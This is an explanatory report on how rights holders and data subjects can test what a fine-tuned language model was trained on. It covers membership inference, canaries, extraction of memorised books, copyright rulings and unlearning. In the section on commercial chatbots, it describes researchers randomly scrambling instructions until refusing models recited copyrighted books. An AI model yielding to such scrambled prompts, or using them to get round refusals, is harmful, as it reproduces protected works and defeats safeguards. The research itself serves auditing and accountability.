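### What each kind of evidence can answer

A training record is evidence of what the supplier showed the model, and tests on the model are evidence of what it learned. The table compares them on the four questions from the beginning, assuming the record is complete and genuine.

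| Question | Training record | Tests on the model |
|---|---|---|
| What subject or behaviour did the fine-tuning teach? | Establishes the subject, but gives only a basis for predicting behaviour | Can establish a behaviour if a test triggers it |
| Was a particular text in the training set? | Answers yes or no | Can support a yes, for example with a copied page, but seldom a no |
| Did unlearning remove a record or a body of knowledge? | Shows which procedure the supplier ran and on what data | Can show that knowledge remains, and give limited evidence that it is gone |
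| Did the fine-tuning teach anything undeclared? | Can reveal undeclared examples, but cannot rule out undeclared effects | Can reveal an undeclared behaviour, but cannot rule one out |

The developer would learn most by using the record to choose her tests. Besides the examples, she should ask for the system prompt used in training, the number of training steps, and the name of any model that wrote or scored the answers. She could then test the adapter under that prompt and in the data's formats, where a hidden behaviour is most likely to appear.

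## Membership tests for copyrighted texts

A novelist who suspects a supplier of fine-tuning a model on her book will seldom get to see a complete training record that would show whether it was used, so she has to look for traces of the book in the model itself. Membership inference does this by measuring how well the model predicts the text. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defined the task for classifiers that an outsider can only query. The paper was concerned with privacy, and one of its test cases used hospital discharge records. Authors and publishers now want to know whether models were trained on their texts so that they can use the answer in copyright disputes.

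### The loss test and the ratio test

The simplest test uses the loss. Training lowers a model's loss on the training examples, so, as *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) explains, text with low loss is more likely to have been among them. If ℓ(x; θ_f) is the fine-tuned model's average loss per token on a text x, the verifier flags x when

ℓ(x; θ_f) < τ

for some threshold τ. The weakness of this test is that some text is easy for any model to predict. A thriller full of stock phrases can have a low loss in a model that never trained on it.

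Comparing the fine-tune with a reference model, ideally its own base model θ₀, corrects for this:

s(x) = ℓ(x; θ₀) − ℓ(x; θ_f)

The ratio test subtracts a text's loss per token in the fine-tuned model from its loss per token in the base model. The difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give the text, divided by its length in tokens. Suppose a passage from the thriller has a loss of 2.1 in the base model and 2.0 in the fine-tuned model, while a passage from the novelist's book has losses of 3.4 and 2.6. The loss test ranks the thriller as more suspicious because its loss in the fine-tuned model is lower, but the ratio test gives the novel the higher score, 0.8 compared with 0.1.

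Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, improved on this by using only the tokens that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, where it gives another token a higher probability. Training has less to change where the model is already right, because of the same factor 1 − p that weakens attribution scores. Their score is the total rise in log-probability from the base model to the fine-tune, divided by the total fall, over the positions the model gets wrong. If the changes at five such positions are +0.6, +0.3, +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, the score is 1.1/0.2, or 5.5. Text from outside the training set tends to score lower, because its total rise is closer to its total fall.

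Across nine combinations of model and dataset, the average AUC was 0.65 for the loss test, 0.78 for the ratio test and 0.90 for the new score. The new score's false alarms were mostly short texts. In one check they averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all the texts outside the training set, so the novelist should test whole pages rather than single sentences.

These tests need token probabilities, and the better ones also need the base model. In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) measured how much the base model helps with diffusion language models, which fill in many missing tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. On two models, their test had average AUCs of 0.90 and 0.94 with the checkpoint from before fine-tuning, and 0.61 and 0.64 without it.

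### Repetition makes fine-tuning data easier to detect

During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model typically trains on each text once, among trillions of tokens. A fine-tuning set is far smaller, and the model often trains on it several times, so each text has a more detectable effect on the model.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how weak the trace of a single reading is. They trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. To test a text against one model, they used 128 others, each trained on a random half of the same pool of documents. About half of these had seen the text, so the researchers could estimate what the loss looks like in each case and compute

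Λ(x) = p(ℓ | trained on x) / p(ℓ | not trained on x)

where ℓ is the tested model's loss on x. An outsider could not run this test, because it requires the pool. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model that had gone once through the standard amount of data for its size. In one of these models, 287 of the 1,000 texts with the strongest evidence of membership were not in the training set.

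Membership tests worked clearly better when a model had trained on the same text more than once. The AUC was 0.620 for a model that went through a dataset once, and 0.744 when the same model was instead trained twice on half of that dataset, which is the same total amount of text. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

Membership tests work better on fine-tuned models, but how much better depends heavily on how the supplier trained them. Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 passages of news text, once by updating every parameter and once with a rank-16 LoRA adapter. The table gives the AUC of their test and the share of training passages it detected at two false positive rates.

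| Model | Fine-tuning | AUC | Detected at 1% | Detected at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Full | 0.993 | 82.6% | 33.1% |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | LoRA | 0.553 | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | Full | 0.998 | 98.6% | 96.1% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | LoRA | 0.835 | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | Full | 0.999 | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | LoRA | 0.840 | 17.6% | 4.3% |

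If the novelist thinks there is a 50% chance that an adapter for Llama-2 was trained on a certain passage, and the test does not flag the passage at a 1% false positive rate, that chance falls only to 45%. For a fully fine-tuned Llama-2, the same result would lower it to 1%.

### What the false positive rate has to measure

These error rates come from experiments in which the researchers knew the training set and drew the texts outside it from the same source. A rights holder has neither advantage. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that a rights holder therefore cannot establish a false positive rate, at least for texts that nobody prepared in advance.

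Their argument starts from the definition of the false positive rate, which is the probability that the test would flag the novel if the supplier had left it out and trained on everything else. Measuring that rate would require training many models on the same data without the novel, and nobody outside the company knows what that data is. For a model like ChatGPT, the training would also be prohibitively expensive. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, so cost is a smaller obstacle for the novelist, but she still lacks the rest of the data.

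The usual substitute is a set of texts that the model certainly did not train on, such as articles published after its training data were collected. If the test flags 1% of them, the verifier takes 1% as the false positive rate. But newer articles mention new events and people, which are harder for the model to predict, so the test may flag older articles simply because they are old.

*LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) showed how large this effect can be. It examined a popular test that averages the loss over a text's least likely tokens. The test separated Wikipedia articles from before 2023, which Pythia models had presumably trained on, from later ones with an AUC of about 0.7. Maini and colleagues then replaced the older articles with articles from the same period that Pythia's makers had held out of training. The AUC was still 0.7, although the model had trained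 on neither group. When both groups came from the same period and only one was in the training set, the AUC fell to about 0.5. For this reason, much of the success reported before 2025 at detecting single pretraining texts is now only of historical interest.

The problem persists in newer work because closed models leave researchers few alternatives. Hallinan, Jung and colleagues tested models that return only text in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025). They gave the model the start of a document, sampled many continuations and measured how much these overlapped with the real one. They still used the Wikipedia benchmark split by date, though they acknowledged the flaw. Their main measure had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64 on this benchmark for GPT-3.5 models, lower than the AUC that a difference in date alone produced for Pythia. They also found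 newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4o harder to test.

A verifier could compare suspected texts from just before the cutoff date with texts from just after it, so that the two groups hardly differ. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the developer may have collected that kind of text a year earlier, in which case none of the suspected texts would be in the training set. A novelist also can't use this method for her book unless it happened to come out just before the cutoff.

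Unpublished drafts are an imperfect comparison for a published chapter, even though they come from the same author and period, because the chapter is usually more polished. Publication can also raise the probability that a model assigns to a text it never trained on. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter" than to the same text with "Leo Osborne", because it had trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction.

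For fine-tunes, comparing against the base model removes part of this problem. If the pretraining data included reviews of the novel, they lowered both models' loss on it, and the ratio test largely cancels that out. But if the supplier fine-tuned on a fan encyclopedia, or on a hundred other novels in the same genre, that would also have lowered the loss on the novel, and the test can't cancel that effect.

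### Paraphrased and poisoned training data

A supplier who expects a lawsuit can also rewrite the text before training on it. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, describe such a dispute with three parties. The prosecutor has a suspect text and can query the model for probabilities. The accused owns the model and may have paraphrased the training data. The judge cannot see the data and must set a threshold above which a score counts as evidence of training. Ertan and colleagues argue that reliable evidence should lead to the same decision whether the accused trained on the original or on a paraphrase.

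The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B three times over on each of five kinds of text: scientific papers, Wikipedia, web pages, forum discussions and medical articles. Language models then paraphrased the training sets, writing three candidates for each section of prose, and the procedure kept the one that best combined similar meaning with different words. Headings, citations and code stayed unchanged. The researchers fine-tuned new models on the paraphrases and tested all the models with the original texts. The table gives the AUCs, averaged here over the five kinds of text.

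| Test | Full, original | Full, paraphrased | LoRA, original | LoRA, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Zlib: loss relative to the text's compressed size | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Lowercase: loss compared with a lower-case copy | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Min-K%: loss on the least likely tokens | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Min-K%++: a rescaled version of Min-K% | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
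| ReCall: change in loss after unrelated text | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| CON-ReCall: contrast between two such changes | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Ratio to a reference model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Bag-of-words: word counts only, no model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The last row is a control. Word counts could not separate the training texts from the others, and all the tests scored close to 0.5 on the model before fine-tuning, so differences in date or style do not explain these results.

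The accused party lost no measurable performance by training on paraphrases instead of the original texts. Three language models graded answers about the material, and the LoRA models trained on paraphrases averaged 52.8, compared with 49.5 for those trained on the originals and 47.8 for the base model.

Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership tests are not sufficient evidence by themselves. Their results for LoRA adapters strongly support this. At a 1% false positive rate, the ratio test detected 17% of the original texts and only 6% after paraphrasing. Their results for full fine-tuning support it less, because the test still detected 86% after paraphrasing. The test might also have done better if its reference had been the true base model instead of OpenLLaMA-7B, a different public model. A more thorough rewrite of the texts, which also removed headings, names, numbers and dates,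 reduced the test's AUC to 0.85 under full fine-tuning and 0.60 under LoRA.

But a judge would not have the matching texts that the benchmark supplied for setting the 1% threshold. The perfect scores in the first column also depend on how the models were trained. Ilić and colleagues kept the checkpoint that did best on unseen text, and their loss test averaged an AUC of only 0.74 on fully fine-tuned GPT-2 models.

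Third parties can also interfere with the evidence, because developers often collect data from websites that anyone can edit. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) show that someone who can place text in the training data can make a membership test flag a work that the developer did not use, or miss one that it did. In their experiments on fine-tuned models, this poisoning made several tests perform well below chance. A third party could therefore cause an honest supplier to be falsely accused. The researchers also prove that a test's accuracy on clean data trades off against its resistance to such poisoning.

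### Dataset inference with matched versions

A book contains hundreds of passages, and a weak signal in each can add up to a strong one. Dataset inference uses this to decide whether a supplier trained on the collection as a whole. Maini and colleagues' procedure compares the suspect texts with a private set that the model cannot have seen:

1. Split both sets into two halves.
2. Compute many membership scores for every text.
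3. On the first halves, fit a linear model that learns which scores separate the two sets.
4. Apply it to the second halves and test whether the average results differ by more than chance would explain.

Suppose training shifts a score by a tenth of its standard deviation. The score is then almost useless for testing a single text, with an AUC of 0.53. With 1,000 texts in each set, the difference between the averages is 0.1/√(2/1000), or 2.2 standard errors. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

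Pooling also magnifies every other difference between the two sets. If the private texts are a tenth of a standard deviation harder to predict because they are less polished, the novelist gets the same result against an innocent supplier. So the two sets have to match much more closely than they would for a test of one passage.

Maini and colleagues ran their test on the Pile, a public collection whose training and held-out parts are random samples of the same sources. They detected every subset with a p-value below 0.1. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had not trained on the data. When they compared held-out texts with other held-out texts, the p-values were all above 0.5. However, a threshold of 0.1 allows one false accusation in every ten tests of models that did not train on the data, which is far too many for a copyright claim.

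Rights holders rarely have a comparison set of similar text that the model has never seen. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating one with a language model and correcting for the differences between real and generated text, which adds another step that the accused can dispute. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data!*, remove the need for token probabilities. They fine-tune the suspect model further on part of the data, through the provider's own service, and measure how much its answers change. Data the model has already seen should change them more. This method gave an AUC of 0.979 on a small Pythia model whose training data are public. It also separated books that GPT-3.5 had presumably trained on from unseen ones, but the unseen books were newer, so the result may reflect the books' dates rather than training. The method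 still needs a comparison set that the model has never seen.

The dependable way to get one is to create it before publication and let chance decide what to publish. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, have a language model rephrase each document several times. Each version favours a different secret selection of words, which acts as a watermark. The owner publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others. Later she computes, for each document i,

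dᵢ = perplexity(published version) − average perplexity(private versions)

and tests whether the average of dᵢ is below zero. All the versions come from the same process, so a model that has seen none of them has no general reason to prefer the published ones. Rastogi and colleagues checked this with a classifier based on word counts. It could not separate versions with different watermarks, but it easily separated human originals from rephrasings in four of five collections. Comparing an author's own published text with machine paraphrases of it would therefore be unsound.

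They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 6.7 billion tokens that included rephrased questions from four benchmarks, with each question appearing once. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data. Their test gave p-values between 0.0000066 and 0.0007, while single-text tests did no better than guessing. Maini and colleagues' older procedure detected only two of the four benchmarks, even with unseen questions from the same benchmarks. In 12 checks on material the model had not trained on, the lowest p-value was 0.07, about what chance would produce in that many checks. *Perturb Your Data* (2025), which also watermarks text by paraphrasing it, reports no false positives on untrained models at a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

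Few novelists would publish a machine's rephrasing of their work. A novelist could instead write two equally polished wordings of each of 200 sentences, toss a coin to decide which to publish, and keep the other private. If the supplier did not use the book, each published wording has an even chance of having the lower loss, even if the model assigns lower loss to some styles than others. The probability that the published wording has the lower loss in 120 or more of the 200 pairs is then about 0.3%. Choosing by coin toss also avoids the difference in polish between drafts and final text. The sentences should be inconspicuous so that reviewers are unlikely to quote them, because a model could learn the published wording from a review.

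### Canaries

A canary is a random string that an author adds to a text before release. Nobody has a reason to quote it because it means nothing. Since the author chooses it at random, she can calculate the false positive rate without knowing anything about the model's training.

Suppose an author makes a list of 1,000 random strings of the same length, picks one at random and hides it in the code of the web page that contains her book. Later she measures a suspect model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the model wasn't trained on the published string, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this string has the lowest loss.

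Zhang and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Take any model whose training did not depend on her choice. It may be badly trained, or have an odd liking for certain strings, but only one string can come first, and the chance that she picked that one is 1/1,000. More generally, if she counts any of the first k places among N strings as a match, then

false positive rate ≤ k/N

Using several canaries makes the test more sensitive because none of them has to rank first. She might hide ten, each picked from its own list of 1,000, and count a canary as a hit if it ranks in the top ten of its list. Each has at most a 1% chance of a false hit, and three or more false hits out of ten would happen about once in 9,000 trials.

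The calculation holds only if she picks the string at random, keeps the other 999 secret and can prove later that she did both, for instance by depositing the sealed list with a notary before publication. Otherwise the supplier can say that she tested the model first and drew up the list to fit the result. Before publication, she should also fix the scoring rule and how many top ranks count as a match. The false-match rate applies to one test of one model, so a publisher who tests 1,000 unrelated models should expect about one false match.

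For a fine-tune, she should run the same ranking on the base model. If the canary string comes first there too, pretraining is enough to explain the match. A match also can't show where the supplier got the text, since another website may have copied the page with the string in it. Once the string is public, someone could also plant it in other text, and a match would then not show that the model was trained on her book.

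If the published string ranks 400th, she has learned little, because the bound covers only false alarms. An adapter that barely memorises ordinary passages may not memorise a random string either. The supplier may also have removed the string, since routine web-page cleaning can delete hidden text and paraphrasing would drop a meaningless string. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, includes a 28-character canary. Its detector raised no false alarms on 528 control texts, but *AgentFairBench* warns that a model could have trained on paraphrased questions that lacked the string.

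*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) reports that canaries would keep an AUC of 0.864 even if a developer paraphrased everything. However, Weinberg trained no models, and the figure comes from a simulation that assumes how much of the signal survives, so it is not evidence that any does. An invented fact could survive paraphrasing, since the false cake recipes in the test models suggest that a model can learn such things from many different wordings. But readers can also repeat an invented fact in their own words, and a model could then learn it without training on the book, which weakens the calculation of the canary's error rate.

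A novelist can't do any of this for an edition that is already on sale. She can add canaries to the next edition, but for the existing text, her strongest evidence from the model would be a long passage that it reproduces word for word.

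## Memorised text as evidence in copyright cases

If a model writes out a page of a novel word for word, a court can ask how likely that would be had the model never trained on the page. For a long passage, that probability is so close to zero that a rough estimate is enough. Nobody can estimate the equivalent probability for a membership score without knowing what else the supplier trained on.

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model that was not trained on a particular novel gave each token of a 50-token passage from it a probability of 50%, which is a generous estimate, it would write the whole passage about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

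### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Extraction means getting a model to output training text that it has memorised. The usual test gives the model 50 tokens from a book and checks whether its most likely continuation matches the next 50 exactly. This gives only a yes or a no. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used a finer measure called probabilistic extraction. For a sequence z of 100 tokens, they computed the probability that the model would continue the first half with exactly the second half:

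p(z) = p(z₅₁ | z₁…z₅₀) × p(z₅₂ | z₁…z₅₁) × … × p(z₁₀₀ | z₁…z₉₉)

They counted a passage as extracted if p(z) was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 attempts. A single run of the model over the passage gives all 50 probabilities, so they could calculate p(z) without making the attempts. They repeated the calculation through the whole book, moving the window forward ten characters each time.

To reach the 0.1% threshold, a 50-token passage needs an average probability of about 87% per token, or a loss of about 0.14. In the earlier example of the ratio test, the passage from the novelist's book looked suspicious with a loss of 2.6 in the fine-tuned model. At that loss, the chance of the model writing 50 tokens of it exactly is less than 1 in 10⁵⁶, so a text can leave a clear statistical trace and still be practically impossible to extract.

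To check for false positives, Cooper and colleagues ran the procedure on books that the models could not have trained on. One was a novel published in 2025, after Meta had finished training its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none of its roughly 62,000 passages had a probability as high as 1 in 10¹⁵. Even with 1,000 attempts at each of these passages, the chance of getting any exact match would be below 1 in 16 million. This result comes from one book, and the margin would be smaller for formulaic text such as contracts or recipes.

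Phi 4's makers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but when tested, it could reproduce four short stretches of a book of essays, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. It had almost certainly learned these from other sources. An extracted passage therefore shows that the model trained on those words, but not that it trained on a particular copy of the book.

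The main experiments covered 14 models with public weights and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. For two of these books, the table gives the share of the text that lay within passages above each of three probability thresholds. All three models in the table had trained on Books3.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
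| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama 3.1 70B memorised almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it reproduced nearly the whole book. But only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3 could be extracted from the model. J. K. Rowling can still cite the extraction of her own book, even if companies cite the low average to argue that memorisation is a rare bug.

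The other rows show that a failed extraction is weak evidence that a book wasn't used. Richard Kadrey sued Meta for training on his books. Meta trained Llama on one of them, *Sandman Slim*, but almost none of it can be extracted. Pythia was trained on *Harry Potter* and can reproduce hardly any of it. Giving the model more of the book first, up to 800 tokens, made more passages extractable, but many still could not be extracted. If one in ten of the books used in training were extractable, and a novelist thought it 50% likely that a supplier had used hers, a failed extraction should lower her estimate only to 47%.

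### Extraction from commercial chatbots

Cooper and colleagues needed the model's token probabilities, but a rights holder facing a commercial chatbot usually has only the text it produces, and the chatbot may refuse to recite a book. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue word for word. They then kept asking for more without supplying any further text from the book.

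Two of the models refused at first, so the researchers randomly scrambled the instruction for them, changing capitals or replacing letters with digits, until a version worked. The table gives the best result for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Scrambled instructions tried | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 76.8% |
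| Grok 3 | 0 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The share counts only long matches. The procedure first joined runs of matching words separated by tiny gaps and discarded runs of under 20 words. It then joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and discarded any under 100 words. Coincidental matches are very unlikely to remain after these steps, but the procedure also misses real copying, for example when the model writes passages in the wrong order.

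GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure partly reflects refusals and does not show that it had memorised little of the book. The settings also differed between models, which makes the four figures a poor basis for ranking them. *Harry Potter* was a favourable choice too. Most of Ahmed and colleagues' experiments on the 11 books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, even though they mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised.

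To show that fine-tuning taught a model her book, the novelist again needs to compare it with the base model. If she has the weights of both, she should compute p(z) in each and count only the passages that cross the threshold in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model. A 500,000-character novel gives about 50,000 windows, which would take a few hours on one graphics processor at the rate of Cooper and colleagues' experiments. Asking the base model to recite the book isn't a reliable check, because its chat training may have taught it to refuse. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a book the base model had already learned could appear for the first time in the fine-tuned model's answers.

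The plaintiff must also show that the system did not look the text up, because a chatbot with web search can copy a page it never trained on.

### Song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. Its lawyers tested the ordinary ChatGPT and custom versions with web search switched off. They asked questions such as "What are the lyrics of" followed by a title. The answers contained much of the lyrics, with changes.

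The Munich Regional Court I ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November 2025. The official text of the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records as undisputed that OpenAI's training data contained the lyrics at issue. Since training on the lyrics was undisputed, GEMA needed the outputs to prove that the trained models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, still contained them, because it claimed that the models themselves were unlawful copies.

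OpenAI replied that its models store no texts, only patterns learned from the whole training set, and that nobody could point to the part of a model that held a given song. It said most of the outputs were inaccurate and made up. It also accused GEMA of provoking these outputs by repeatedly trying prompts and telling the custom chatbots that they were experts who knew all song lyrics.

The court disagreed and held that where the training data are known, comparing them with the answers to simple prompts can prove memorisation, provided the text is long enough. It also held that a work counts as fixed in the model even if training has broken it up into parameters and no separate file can be identified. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, though it accepted that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes them. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models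 and answers, to disclose how far it had used them and what it had earned, and to pay damages. OpenAI had told the court that removing a particular text from a trained model was beyond the current state of research.

The court mentioned a second method for cases where the training data are unknown: measuring how confident the model is in its output. Probabilistic extraction does this strictly, with a high threshold and controls. An ordinary perplexity score is less strict, for the same reasons that membership tests are unreliable in court. The judges did not have to choose between the two because OpenAI did not dispute the training.

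The same court ruled for GEMA again on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, an American company whose model generates music. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the case concerned six well-known works. As in the earlier case, neither side disputed that the company had trained on the works, and relatively simple prompts made the model reproduce them. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work with some loss of detail. The ruling extended to training in the United States.

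The OpenAI ruling was still under appeal in August 2026, according to Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*. The EU's highest court may also affect the outcome, since its interpretation of EU copyright law binds German judges. In November 2026, an adviser to that court suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini models' answers infringe copyright, as Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported. The adviser's opinion does not bind the court.

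### Photographs in London

A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over the image-generating model Stable Diffusion. Getty originally claimed that training the model had infringed its copyright, but withdrew this claim during the trial because it admitted having no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom (Tobitt, 2025). The judge, Joanna Smith, wrote that Getty might be able to bring such a case wherever the training did happen.

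The judge accepted that exposure to copyright works had altered the model's weights, but Getty lacked evidence of where that training had happened. Better evidence that Stability AI had used the photographs would therefore not have saved the claim.

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned importing the model into the UK. Getty argued that making the weights would have infringed its copyright if done in the UK, so distributing them there was also unlawful (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The claim could succeed only if the model was an "infringing copy". The judge held that it was not, because it "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (judgment quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory).

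*The Freelance* describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the Getty ruling. They do conflict on whether weights can be a copy, but the claimants also argued different things. GEMA argued that the lyrics were in the model and had outputs as evidence. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy. A London court might therefore rule differently if shown a model that recites whole works.

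IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports that Getty has permission to appeal on this point, and that the judge refused Stability AI permission to appeal a finding that it had infringed Getty's trade marks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the copyright appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. If Getty wins, a British rights holder could succeed by proving that a model was trained on her work abroad, without extracting any of it from the model.

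### Company records in the United States

In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), authors sued Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the judge ruled that training on their books was lawful. Ertan and colleagues point out that he relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, and considered no technical analysis of the model. He did not need a membership test because Anthropic's records showed whether the books were in the training data.

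The records also hurt Anthropic's case more than any test of the model could have. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the judge found Anthropic had stored more than 7 million pirated books, and that the company later settled for $1.5 billion. Extracting text from Claude might have shown that it had memorised a book, but could not have shown whether Anthropic had bought the book or downloaded it from a pirate site.

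Kadrey's case against Meta, also decided in 2025, ended in Meta's favour. Ahmed and colleagues note that the judges in both cases remarked on the lack of compelling evidence that the models could reproduce the plaintiffs' works. Neither ruling therefore settles what would happen if an author had such evidence. Kadrey could hardly have produced it from *Sandman Slim*, even though Meta had trained on the book.

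In a third American case, the evidence was the training material itself. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool using questions and answers derived from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. In 2025, the trial judge compared the questions with Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points in a court opinion. He found copying where a question closely followed a headnote but not the opinion it summarised. This ruled out the possibility that both had merely drawn on the same public text, much as comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model rules out text the base model already knew. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling against Ross on 29 September 2026, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026) reported.

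Unlike the judge in Ertan and colleagues' imagined dispute, American courts can sometimes get access to the training data, because each side has to give the other access to relevant evidence before trial. Lawyers for the New York Times and other newspapers suing OpenAI searched its training data on computers the company provided. In November 2024, they told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their results. OpenAI disputed their account. Such a search can support the conclusion that a text was not in the training data only if the company has kept all the data and hands over all of it.

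### The same evidence for a small fine-tune

None of these courts had to infer from a model's output alone that a company had trained on a work. The table lists the evidence that mattered most in each case and whether a novelist could expect to find similar evidence for a small private fine-tune.

| Case | Decisive evidence | For a small private fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI, GEMA v Suno | Undisputed training, and outputs from simple prompts | The supplier may deny the training, and the novelist may have no way to prompt the model |
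| Getty v Stability AI | No proof that training took place in the UK | The supplier may have rented computers in any country, and only it and the cloud provider would know |
| Bartz v Anthropic | Company documents and admissions | Files and payment records may exist, but she would probably have to sue to see them |
| Thomson Reuters v Ross | The training material, compared with the originals | Easy to check because the dataset is small, if the supplier kept it |

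OpenAI would have struggled to deny using famous lyrics because it trained on so much of the public web. A supplier who fine-tuned on a few hundred novels could more easily deny using a particular book, unless the law presumes use and requires the supplier to disprove it.

Extraction could still work if the supplier trained every parameter and made many passes over the book. It is much less likely to work on a briefly trained LoRA adapter. Ilić and colleagues' membership test missed most of a Llama-2 adapter's training passages, and extraction requires far stronger memorisation than a membership test does.

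The novelist's best option is then to get the dataset through a lawsuit. A few extracted passages, or a canary that ranks first in its list, could help persuade a judge to order the supplier to hand over the dataset. She should ask early for an order to preserve the data, since a fine-tuning service such as Oracle's keeps no copy once the training job ends.

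## Checking that a record was deleted from a fine-tuned model

Suppose a patient learns that the medical adapter's training set contains her messages and asks the supplier to delete them. The supplier can easily erase the files, but the adapter has already learned from them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances but, as Gulati and Wunder note, does not define how to test a trained model for what remains of the deleted data.

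Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on specified data. That data, here the patient's messages, is the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The usual standard of success is the retraining reference, a model trained from the same starting point by the same procedure on the retain set alone. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call retraining by the model's owner in this way exact unlearning. Approximate unlearning saves money by adjusting the existing model until it resembles a retrained one.

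Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, give the usual formal version of that resemblance. Training involves random choices, so the unlearned model U and the retrained model R are both random. For every set T of possible models, the definition requires

Pr[U ∈ T] ≤ e^ε Pr[R ∈ T] + δ

and the same with U and R swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. Proofs that a method satisfies this exist mainly for simple cases such as linear models. For a language model, someone has to run tests.

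### One deletion request, step by step

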